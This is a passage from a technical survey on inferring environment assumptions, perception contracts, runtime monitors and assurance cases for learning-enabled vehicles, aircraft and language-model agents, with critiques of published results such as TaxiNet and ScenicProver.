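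*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* uses the preimage of a contract in a similar way. For an estimate y, the preimage contains every true state x for which y lies in M(x). Miao, Darir and Mitra have the controller act as if the riskiest of these states were the true one. If the car ahead could be anywhere between 20 and 30 metres away, the controller assumes 20.

The experiments used simulated cruise control, in which a car follows its lane and keeps its distance from another vehicle. Three tracks, six weather settings and three controllers give 54 scenarios. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with the real perception networks. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and lengthened journeys by 2.8% on average.

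Miao and colleagues found that in the 12 remaining failures, the true state lay outside the computed preimage. They had learned the preimage from data, and it contained the true state 91.2% of the time on held-out data. The correction prevented failure in all 15 bad-weather scenarios with one controller, 12 with another and six with the third, although all three used the same perception networks and learned preimage. The best controller may have tolerated states outside the preimage, or it may have avoided the situations in which they occur.

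The method also assumes that an action that is safe in one state is safe in every less risky state. This is reasonable for the distance to the car ahead, since braking for a 20-metre gap is also safe at 30 metres. The assumption fails for position in the lane if we measure risk by distance from the centre, as Miao and colleagues do in their example. Both edges of the lane are then equally risky, but steering right is safe at the left edge and dangerous at the right. If the preimage contains states on both sides, choosing the riskiest one could make matters worse.

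### Mining conditions from simulated runs

One can also infer environment conditions without a contract by simulating the whole system many times, labeling each run safe or unsafe, and learning which values of the environment variables separate the two groups. A decision tree over fog and light would return boxes, such as "fog below 0.3 and light above 0.6". This method needs no model of the controller, but it doesn't prove that the inferred conditions are sufficient for safety.

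Conditions that change during a run need a more expressive description than a box. In *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models*, Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic (2020) use *signal temporal logic*, whose formulas combine inequalities with phrases such as "always during the first 20 seconds" and "at some point within 5 seconds". For example, if a component delays its input by one second and its output must be positive from second 1 to second 100, the right condition is that the input is positive from second 0 to second 99.

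Their algorithm tries formula templates from shortest to longest and learns the numbers to put in each. It uses a *robustness value*, which measures how far a signal is from violating or satisfying a formula. A signal with a maximum of 1, for example, satisfies "always below 3" with a robustness of 2. The algorithm computes this value for several settings of the template and trains a decision tree on the results. The tree can be translated back into logic because a robustness above 0.5 for "always below 3" means "always below 2.5".

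When a formula classifies the labelled runs accurately enough, a search tool looks for an input that satisfies the formula but leads to a bad output. The algorithm adds any such input to the bad examples and continues learning. If the tool finds none within its simulation budget, the algorithm returns the formula.

Mohammadinejad and colleagues tested this on a component with two inputs whose output becomes too large if the second input falls below zero within 3 seconds of the first doing so. The learned condition requires the second input to stay at or above zero for 5 seconds whenever the first is negative. This condition is easy to read and rules out the fault, but it is stricter than necessary because it also rejects cases where the second input turns negative 4 seconds after the first, which the component handles correctly.

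The time operators make the conditions much shorter. In another dataset, one signal follows the other after a delay. A single temporal formula separates its two classes, while an ordinary decision tree over the individual time points grew to 179 nodes and was right half the time, no better than guessing.

Their definition requires an environment assumption to guarantee the output requirement for every input, but the algorithm establishes only that a search of limited length found no exception. *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021) pairs the learning step with model checking, which examines all the behaviours of a model. Its tool, EPIcuRus, uses genetic programming to produce candidate formulas by varying and recombining earlier ones. The engineers who developed a microsatellite helped evaluate the assumptions that the tool produced for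 it. Most of the methods in the earlier sections lack such a check on readability.

Simulated failures can also guide changes to the controller. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (Ghosh, Pant et al., 2021) uses unsafe runs to build a simple model of the perception errors, designs a controller that tolerates them, and searches for new unsafe runs. The method stops when the search finds none within a fixed number of iterations. Because the model is built only from unsafe runs, it describes perception in the situations where the controller is vulnerable and may be inaccurate elsewhere. The paper applies the method to simulated lane keeping and automatic braking.

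### Learning an operational design domain

Engineers usually state the conditions for a whole vehicle as an operational design domain. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) lists road types, speed ranges and environmental conditions as typical contents. The vehicle should also detect when the conditions no longer hold and reach a safe state. In aviation, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) divides the domain among the layers of the design, so that a machine-learning subsystem has its own domain. The environments that DaRePC keeps could serve as a domain for the landing system's camera and network.

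*Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes a framework that learns a system's operational design domain as a monitor. The monitor takes a sequence of observations the system can make during operation and predicts whether the system is about to leave its domain. The framework refines the monitor using counterexamples, which are cases where the prediction is wrong. It treats the machine-learning components as black boxes, so the size of the networks doesn't matter.

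A prediction has to come early enough for the system to react, and an alarm at the moment the car leaves its lane is too late. If a car needs 3 seconds to slow down safely, the training label for each moment should be whether a violation follows within the next 3 seconds or somewhat longer. A longer warning time leaves more time to react but causes more false alarms, because many situations that look dangerous end without a violation.

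Cluitmans's thesis, *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, applies a variation of this kind of framework to one driving scenario. He chose decision trees because people can read them and they train quickly. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues (2026) learn a probabilistic model of the system's behaviour and then use it to predict violations. Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026) learn monitors for systems that have several AI controllers.

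All of these monitors learn from a limited set of runs, so, like the mined activation patterns, they may fail in situations that the runs did not include.

### How an inferred environment condition fails

*The simulator leaves out a factor.* The quadcopter experiments provide a clear example. The position of the landing pad came from the camera and the position of the drone from a separate tracking system, with no synchronisation between the two. Sun and colleagues trained the inverse contract with one camera buffer setting and then tested it with others, which made the images lag further behind:

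| Camera buffer size | 1 (as in training) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid misses the true position | 0.19% | 0.93% | 2.05% | 4.07% | 11.05% |

A condition on light, distance and speed would have held throughout, even as the miss rate rose almost sixtyfold. A missing factor therefore appears as a drop in conformance that none of the listed variables explains, and the errors may instead cluster by date, airport or camera. Seshia and colleagues doubt that one can always list the factors in advance, and think it may be impossible for a car in rush-hour traffic. Miao and colleagues leave the choice of factors to domain experts.

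*The system can't observe a variable.* A simulator reports the exact density of the fog, but a car can't measure it directly. Developers run into this problem as soon as they try to build the monitor. They usually use a substitute, such as a visibility estimate, and errors in the substitute cause late alarms or unnecessary stops.

Even when the system can measure a variable, the monitor must allow for sensor error. If the safe range of ambient light is 0.6 to 1.15 and the light sensor can be off by 0.1, the monitor can safely accept only readings from 0.7 to 1.05, which removes more than a third of the range. An independent light sensor is preferable to measuring light from the camera image used for the position estimate, because glare that hides the runway could also distort the light reading.

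*Rare failures remain in a region labelled safe.* A 90% conformance target is an average. In the landing study, the radius of the contract depends on the aircraft's state but not on the light. If one lighting condition makes up less than a tenth of the samples, the contract could still meet its target even if the network were wrong on every image in that condition. The refinement procedure might not remove the condition, because it stops dropping environments once the safety check passes.

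Averages hide such failures, but separate figures for each small part of the environment can reveal them. Li and colleagues help with this by colouring their map of the safe environments by conformance. A run that leaves the computed set of states, as one landing did, is another sign of such a failure. Random testing is slow to find a failure that occurs in only one flight in 10,000, so it makes sense to search for unsafe runs deliberately, as both Mohammadinejad and colleagues and Ghosh and colleagues do.

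The landing, drone-racing and cruise-control results all come from simulated images, which differ from those of a real camera. Li and colleagues used the actual perception code in both of their case studies, but plan to test on real hardware in future work. They also warn that their guarantees depend on the data in operation having the same distribution as the sampled data.

To detect a difference, engineers need real images with an independent measurement of the true state, like the one the tracking system supplied for the quadcopter. They can then measure conformance in the nominal environment. If it is lower there than in simulation, the rendered images are probably the cause. If it matches there but falls on certain days or at certain places, the cause is more likely a missing factor.

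### Weakest, monitorable or readable

Seshia and colleagues want assumptions that a system can monitor and a person can understand, and accept that these may have to be stronger than the weakest ones. Their example is a vehicle that must keep a minimum distance from every object. Stating this requirement takes only distance sensors, but the vehicle could also track traffic lights, the number and speed of nearby vehicles, whether a human drives each one, and what that driver intends to do.

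An assumption with more variables can distinguish more situations, so it can permit more of the safe ones. Suppose the vehicle is safe in light fog, and also in moderate fog if the car ahead has its rear lights on. Unless the monitor can detect the lights, it has to stop the vehicle in all moderate fog. But the vehicle has to monitor every variable in the assumption, and some, such as a driver's intentions, are much harder to observe than rear lights.

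Readability, like monitoring, favors a simple description of the safe environments. For the landing aircraft, these environments form an irregular patchwork. The rule "ambient light between 0.6 and 1.15" is short, but it includes the glare and leaves out the dim scenes in which the sun helps. Adding "and a sun angle below 0.25 radians" excludes the glare, but also any acceptable combinations at larger angles. A computer can store the full map and look up the current conditions, but a pilot would probably prefer the shorter rule.

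Seshia and colleagues suggest that good assumptions may be easier to extract during system design, for example when engineers synthesise the controller. The cruise-control results support this. With the corrected perception and the best of the three controllers, the car was safe in all six weather settings on all three tracks, so the condition is the full range of the tests. With the worst controller, it was safe on two tracks in the second-heaviest fog and rain but on none in the next lighter setting. No limit on fog or rain describes that pattern, so an accurate condition would have to list the safe combinations of weather and track.

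## Using inferred conditions in a system safety argument

An assessor who decides whether a system may operate needs more than a set of separate proofs. Engineers therefore write an *assurance case*, a structured argument that breaks a safety claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each one. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, describe such arguments as commonplace in certification for civil aviation, defence and infrastructure. For the aircraft that taxis by camera, the argument has five links:

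| Link | Claim | Evidence | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Light, weather and taxiway meet a condition E | Measurements in operation; judgement that E lists every factor that matters | The operator and people who know the site |
| Images | In E, images taken in each true state meet the input precondition for that state | A sample of images with known true states | Test engineers with a simulator or an independent position sensor |
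| Network | Every image that meets the precondition gives an output that meets the postcondition | Proof | Anyone with the network's weights and a solver |
| Fit | The postconditions together imply the system's assumption | A short proof, or none if the engineer copied the postconditions from the assumption | A control engineer who reads both |
| System | Under the assumption, the aircraft stays within its limits | Proof about a model; judgement and driving tests for the model itself | Control engineers |

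The claim about images refers to the true state because the assumption does. In state (2, 2), for example, where the aircraft is on the right of the taxiway and pointing right, only three of the nine possible estimates are safe. A solver could in principle prove that every image in some set leads to one of those three, but checking whether the set contains the images the camera produces in that state requires images with known true states.

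Proving one step of a safety argument doesn't make up for a gap in another. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about component guarantees in general, which mean little until someone has shown that their assumptions about the environment hold.

Engineers can also test the image and network links together. They take images from each true state in E, run the network, and count how often the estimate is acceptable, as when fitting a perception contract. The argument then needs no input precondition, but it no longer has a proof that covers unusual images.

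The combined test is the realistic option for TaxiNet. Its dense layers use ELU neurons, whose output follows a curve when the weighted sum is negative, so fixing which neurons are on doesn't make the network linear. The methods that depend on linear regions therefore don't apply directly.

Separating the links helps when engineers retrain the network, because they can keep the fit and system links. They have to repeat the network proof and the image sample, and they may have to redraw E, since the new network may fail under different lighting.

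### Where the terms fail to match

Each link in the safety argument uses different terms, so two neighbouring claims can both be true without one supporting the next. The environment condition is about fog and sun angle, the input precondition is about pixels or neurons, the assumption is about intervals of estimated position, and the safety limits are in metres and degrees.

Zheng and colleagues treat every translation between such terms as something to prove. They warn that a faulty translation can produce correctly formatted data and still invalidate the reasoning that follows. They recommend that each interface state its units, coordinate system, time span and uncertainty, along with the conditions under which the output should be reliable. A component operating outside those conditions should report "unknown" instead of an ordinary value.

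For TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues translate the specification for state (2, 2) back into metres, but the printed version contains two small errors. It puts an estimate of exactly 2.7 metres in both the centre and right-hand intervals, and it ends the right-hand interval just short of 8 metres, although the safety limit allows 8. These errors hardly matter for safety, but a solver would apply the intervals exactly as written. A more important problem is that the network's outputs are scaled to lie within the safe range, so no output value can indicate that the aircraft has left the taxiway.

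The percentage reported from testing may also not be the one an assessor needs. Test engineers usually report the share of single images with an acceptable estimate, whereas an assessor wants to know about whole journeys. If 99.9% of estimates are acceptable and errors are independent, a journey of 1,000 estimates has a 63% chance of containing at least one unacceptable estimate.

### How close TaxiNet comes to its assumption

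We can use the error rates in the appendix by Păsăreanu and colleagues to see how well the network meets the assumption. In state (2, 2), it recognises the position as "right" with probability 0.602 and reports "centre" otherwise. It recognises the heading as "right" with probability 0.516 and reports "straight" with probability 0.377. If the two errors are independent, as the model assumes, the acceptable estimates have these probabilities:

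- (2, 2), the exact answer: 0.602 × 0.516 = 0.311
- (2, 0): 0.602 × 0.377 = 0.227
- (1, 2): 0.398 × 0.516 = 0.205

The exact answer therefore occurs 31% of the time and a safe one 74%. The same calculation for the other states gives:

| True state (position, heading) | Exact estimate | Acceptable estimate |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) centre, straight | 64.9% | 100% |
| (1, 1) centre, left | 92.1% | 99.8% |
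| (0, 0) left, straight | 21.5% | 98.6% |
| (0, 1) left, left | 30.5% | 97.1% |
| (1, 2) centre, right | 49.6% | 89.6% |
| (2, 0) right, straight | 40.6% | 87.9% |
| (2, 2) right, right | 31.1% | 74.3% |

Deriving the requirement from the system changes which state most needs work. A test of exact accuracy would rank (0, 0) as the worst state, but almost all the errors there are harmless. The state that most needs work is (2, 2), whose mirror image, (0, 1), does far better. The network recognises a heading to the left 95.7% of the time but a heading to the right only 51.6% of the time. If it recognised both equally well, with the same low rate of mistaking a turned aircraft for a straight one, the share of acceptable estimates in (2, 2) would rise to about 98%.

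Even so, the network doesn't meet the assumption that it never produces an unacceptable estimate. An engineer could replace "never" with a small probability. Suppose a journey takes 1,000 estimates and the operator tolerates a 1% chance that any of them is unacceptable. The rate per estimate must then be about one in 100,000, and supporting that with 95% confidence would take around 300,000 independent images without a failure. Even if none of the dataset's 11,108 images had produced an unacceptable estimate, the chance of at least one on such a journey could still be as high as 24%.

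Narrowing the environment condition would help somewhat. Watson and colleagues found that the network estimated heading much more accurately on bright images than on dark ones, so the operator could restrict taxiing by camera to bright light. The rates would still be far from one in 100,000. To complete the argument, engineers would have to add other sensors, change the controller so that a single bad estimate does no harm, or stop the aircraft when the monitor detects a forbidden estimate.

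### Combining proofs, tests and assumptions

ScenicProver is a tool for building an assurance case when the links have different kinds of evidence. The user divides the system into components and gives each a contract with an assumption and a guarantee. The user also writes a program that generates random scenarios, such as traffic in different weather. Each contract then needs one of three kinds of evidence:

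- *A test.* The tool runs a number of simulations, counts the successes and calculates a lower limit on the probability that the contract holds, at a chosen level of confidence.
- *A proof.* The user supplies a proof in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step. A valid proof gives a probability of 1.
- *An assumption.* The user states a probability and a confidence, for instance from a manufacturer's data sheet.

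If one contract holds with probability at least p and another with probability at least q, both hold with probability at least p + q − 1, even if their failures tend to coincide. The tool multiplies the two confidence levels, which is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent, and two tests that rely on the same faulty simulator are not.

Vin and colleagues demonstrate the tool on automatic emergency braking. They imagine a regulator who requires a car to keep a minimum distance from the one ahead in a given share of cases, with a given confidence. The car has three distance sensors and uses the median of their readings. The manufacturers guarantee that the radar is accurate to within 0.1 metres if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and that the laser is equally accurate if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera that uses machine learning, has no guarantee.

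When the radar and the laser are both accurate, the median must be too, because it is either equal to one of their readings or between them, whatever the camera reads. Lean can check this argument, so the 35% of scenarios in which both guarantees apply need no simulation. The tool used all eight hours of computing time on the rest, and established that the distance is accurate in at least 95.59% of all scenarios. Vin and colleagues assume that the brakes perform as specified with a probability of at least 99%. The probability that both hold is therefore at least 0.9559 + 0.99 − 1, or 94.59%, at 99.8% confidence. Without the manufacturers' guarantees, the same computing time gave only 91.55%.

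The counts in the appendix cast doubt on this improvement. With the guarantees, and leaving out rejected scenarios, the distance was inaccurate in 197 of 5,519 scenarios, or 3.6%. Without the guarantees, it was inaccurate in 220 of 3,594, or 6.1%. Both figures are for the same sensors and scenario program, and the difference is much too large to be chance. Either the two samples differ in some way that the paper doesn't explain, or the simulated sensors sometimes miss their guaranteed accuracy. If they do miss it, the proof has a false premise and 94.59% is too high. An assessor can run the same check on any argument of this kind by simulating some of the scenarios supposedly settled by proof.

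The case study also contains no neural network. Its simulated camera returns the true distance plus a little random noise, so the results show how to combine evidence but not whether a real perception network would pass.

In a second case study, a drone flies along a wall in wind. The drone met all its requirements in each of the 1,738 simulations outside the sensors' and airframe's rated conditions. Another 1,980 scenarios fell inside those conditions, and the tool counted them as successes without simulating them. This raised the lower limit on the success rate from 99.61% for testing alone to 99.81%, which halved the upper limit on the failure rate without extra computation. The improvement is valid only if the assumptions about sensor accuracy and flight response hold.

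The proofs for the braking system took considerable time to write by hand. For the drone, Vin and colleagues had Claude Code, an AI programming tool, write them in a few minutes. An assessor doesn't need to trust the AI, because Lean checks the proofs and ScenicProver uses the contracts to generate the statements to be proved. The assessor still has to read the contracts, since Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

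A percentage of scenarios also depends on how often each kind of scenario occurs. The tested scenarios had a lower limit of 93.34%. If 35% of scenarios are settled by proof, the overall limit is about 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.9334, or 95.7%. On a route with more rain and narrower vehicles, the share settled by proof might be 10%, and the overall limit would drop to 94.0%. The environment condition in such a case includes both a set of permitted conditions and a claim about their frequency, which the operator has to check against real traffic. Vin and colleagues also state that their test results hold only for the simulated system and leave the difference between simulation and reality for future work.

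### Monitoring several assumptions at once

ScenicProver's percentages describe a system before it goes into use. During operation, the safety argument depends on whether its assumptions hold at that moment. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) attaches a monitor to each assumption of a safety proof. Each monitor gives the probability that its assumption holds, based on recent observations. The method then combines these probabilities into one figure for the whole proof.

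Each monitor must be *calibrated*, meaning that when it reports a probability of 80%, the assumption holds about 80% of the time. The simplest way to combine two calibrated monitors is to multiply their outputs, but this is correct only if the assumptions are independent. The table shows how much dependence can affect the combined probability when each assumption holds with probability 90%.

| | Independent | Always fail together | Never fail together |
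|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 81% | 90% | 80% |
| At least one holds | 99% | 90% | 100% |

Treating the assumptions as independent introduces little error when a proof needs both to hold, but it can greatly understate the risk when a proof needs only one of two redundant sensors to work. For example, if a camera and a lidar each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 1% of the time. If fog causes all of these failures and always disables both sensors, they fail together 10% of the time.

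Ruchkin and colleagues say that treating assumptions as independent is cautious unless they share a cause of failure. This is right for redundant sensors. But when both assumptions must hold, as in their two case studies, a shared cause means that multiplying the probabilities underestimates the chance that both hold, which errs on the safe side. The danger in that case is that the same cause misleads both monitors, so they report high confidence while both assumptions fail.

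Small calibration errors add up quickly in their theorem for the product. If each monitor's output is within 5 percentage points of the truth and the product is 0.9, the theorem guarantees only a probability of 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, that both assumptions hold.

The case studies are a simulated car that has to gather speed to climb a hill and a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. Both have a neural network as the controller. One assumption concerns the vehicle's state, and the other concerns whether its motion and measurements match the model used in the proof. The researchers scored each monitor by how often it gives a higher confidence to a safe moment than to an unsafe one, where guessing would score 0.5:

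| Predicting safety from | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| State monitor | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Model monitor | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Combining the monitors helps, but the product isn't reliable enough to be the only safeguard. In the worst confidence range, it overstated the probability of safety by about 18 percentage points in both studies. Recalibrating the monitors to give more conservative estimates fixed this for the underwater vehicle but not for the car. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using the combined monitor as an early warning, not to make the final decision about safety.

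Their results also depend on assumptions that are close to the weakest. When the assumptions failed, the car succeeded only 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time, so a violated assumption was a good indicator of danger. An under-approximation with low coverage would cause more false alarms. For example, a monitor for "a on, b off" on the two-input network would raise an alarm on 5/12 of the inputs that are fine. The safety proof would remain sound, but operators would soon learn to ignore the alarm.

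### Describing what a network does and what it should do

Inferred conditions seem to offer a substitute for requirements that nobody has written. Păsăreanu and colleagues, for example, propose using the assumptions they generate as safety requirements for developing new networks.

One objection to using inferred conditions in a safety argument is that they describe what the trained network does, which may not be what anyone intended. Suppose a network had learned to find the centre of the taxiway from the grass at its edges instead of the painted line. A decision tree could find a neuron pattern that guarantees the estimate "centre", and a solver could prove the guarantee. The proof would be correct, but no one could tell from it that the network goes wrong where the grass is wider on one side.

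Zheng and colleagues have a similar concern about specifications that language models propose from documents or recorded runs, which can be consistent and plausible but still miss the intended requirement. They recommend treating each specification as a hypothesis and recording its source, the conditions it depends on and how far anyone has validated it. The same advice makes sense for conditions mined from neurons.

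But the objection doesn't apply to every link. A descriptive condition is enough for the network link, which only requires a true description of the network. The postcondition expresses what the system is intended to do, and for TaxiNet it comes from the taxiway width and the heading limit, without reference to any network. It would be a mistake to take both the precondition and the postcondition from the network and call the result a safety requirement.

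Conditions derived from the system have a milder form of the problem, because they depend on the particular controller that was built. TaxiNet's assumption accepts all nine estimates, including inaccurate ones, when the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight, because in the model the aircraft is then far enough from the edge to survive one wrong command. Replacing the controller could change which estimates are acceptable without changing what counts as good perception.

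Another reply is that a description lets people compare what the network does with what they want. This worked for the collision-avoidance network, where a plot showed advice to turn towards the other aircraft, but a specialist must be able to read the condition.

Engineers can also use labels to convey what they intend, by learning rules that separate correct outputs from incorrect ones, but these rules may not hold on new images, as happened with the rules learned for CLIP. So the objection is right about conditions that engineers use on their own as specifications, but it is much weaker when the postcondition comes from the system and the condition is one step in the proof.

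### Extending contracts to language-model agents

A language-model agent receives instructions in ordinary language, makes a plan and carries it out with software tools or a robot. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose a chain of contracts for such agents. Each guarantee holds with some probability and supplies the assumption for the next layer:

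- The *user layer* checks the plan against the user's intent, the applicable rules and ethical constraints before the agent observes its surroundings.
- The *operational layer* uses sensor data to decide whether the agent may act in the current situation, and with how much autonomy.
- The *functional layer* checks movements and control signals while the agent acts.

In one example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms before 15:00, bring water if a resident needs it, and not disturb anyone during rest periods. The user layer rejects a plan that leaves out the water or takes an active camera through a bathroom. The operational layer blocks the visit to one room because of a clinical procedure there, and allows travel through a dimly lit corridor only at reduced speed. If each of the three guarantees holds with at least 99% probability, all three hold with at least 97% probability.

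Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer could do this, because the information for each check becomes available at a different time. They note that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a safety benchmark, and that the agents did much worse on safe behaviour (30.4%) than on safe content (68.4%). They accept that these results are consistent with their argument but don't prove it. The argument does show that checks have to happen at several stages. Their claim that there must be three layers is partly a matter of definition, since they count a single component that does all three checks as a hidden version of the three-layer structure.

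The proposal extends the operational design domain, which usually covers the physical surroundings, the sensors and the context, to include who has authorised the action and which social or privacy rules apply. Some of these conditions are easy to check. A record can have a yes-or-no entry for whether a room is closed for a procedure, and a speed limit is a number. Once the user layer has turned a request into permitted rooms, times and speeds, the remaining links resemble those for the taxiing aircraft.

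That first translation is the difficult step. For TaxiNet, engineers can place a simulated aircraft in state (2, 2), vary the light and collect as many images as they need. Engineers have no similar list of variables for generating every way a caregiver might phrase a request, or every document the agent might read while handling it. Even with a sample of requests, people would have to decide what each user meant, and they may disagree. Bensalem and colleagues list converting informal intent into something a computer can verify as an open problem.

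The probabilities are also harder to estimate. Steps in one session depend on each other, so 1,000 steps from ten sessions provide much less evidence than 1,000 separate trials. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that conditions can change after deployment and that several agents may act together. Attackers add another difficulty, because a failure rate measured on ordinary requests does not reliably predict how the agent will handle text written to make it fail. Language models are known to be vulnerable to such attacks.

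Existing tools are most convincing when the rule is already precise. Bensalem and colleagues report that one tool that enforces rules about the order of actions achieved perfect compliance on retail and airline benchmarks. An engineer can write the postcondition for such rules directly and check every proposed action against it, and so does not need to infer which inputs lead to a permitted action.

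Zheng and colleagues go further with the *Simplex architecture*, in which a capable but unverified controller runs the system while a monitor watches it. If the monitor can no longer confirm that continuing is safe, a simple verified controller takes over. This requires almost no assumptions about the language model, since the system should stay safe whatever the model outputs. But the monitor and the backup controller still need the positions of the robot, the walls and the people. If these come from a camera and a perception network, engineers again have to show in which environments the network's estimates are good enough.
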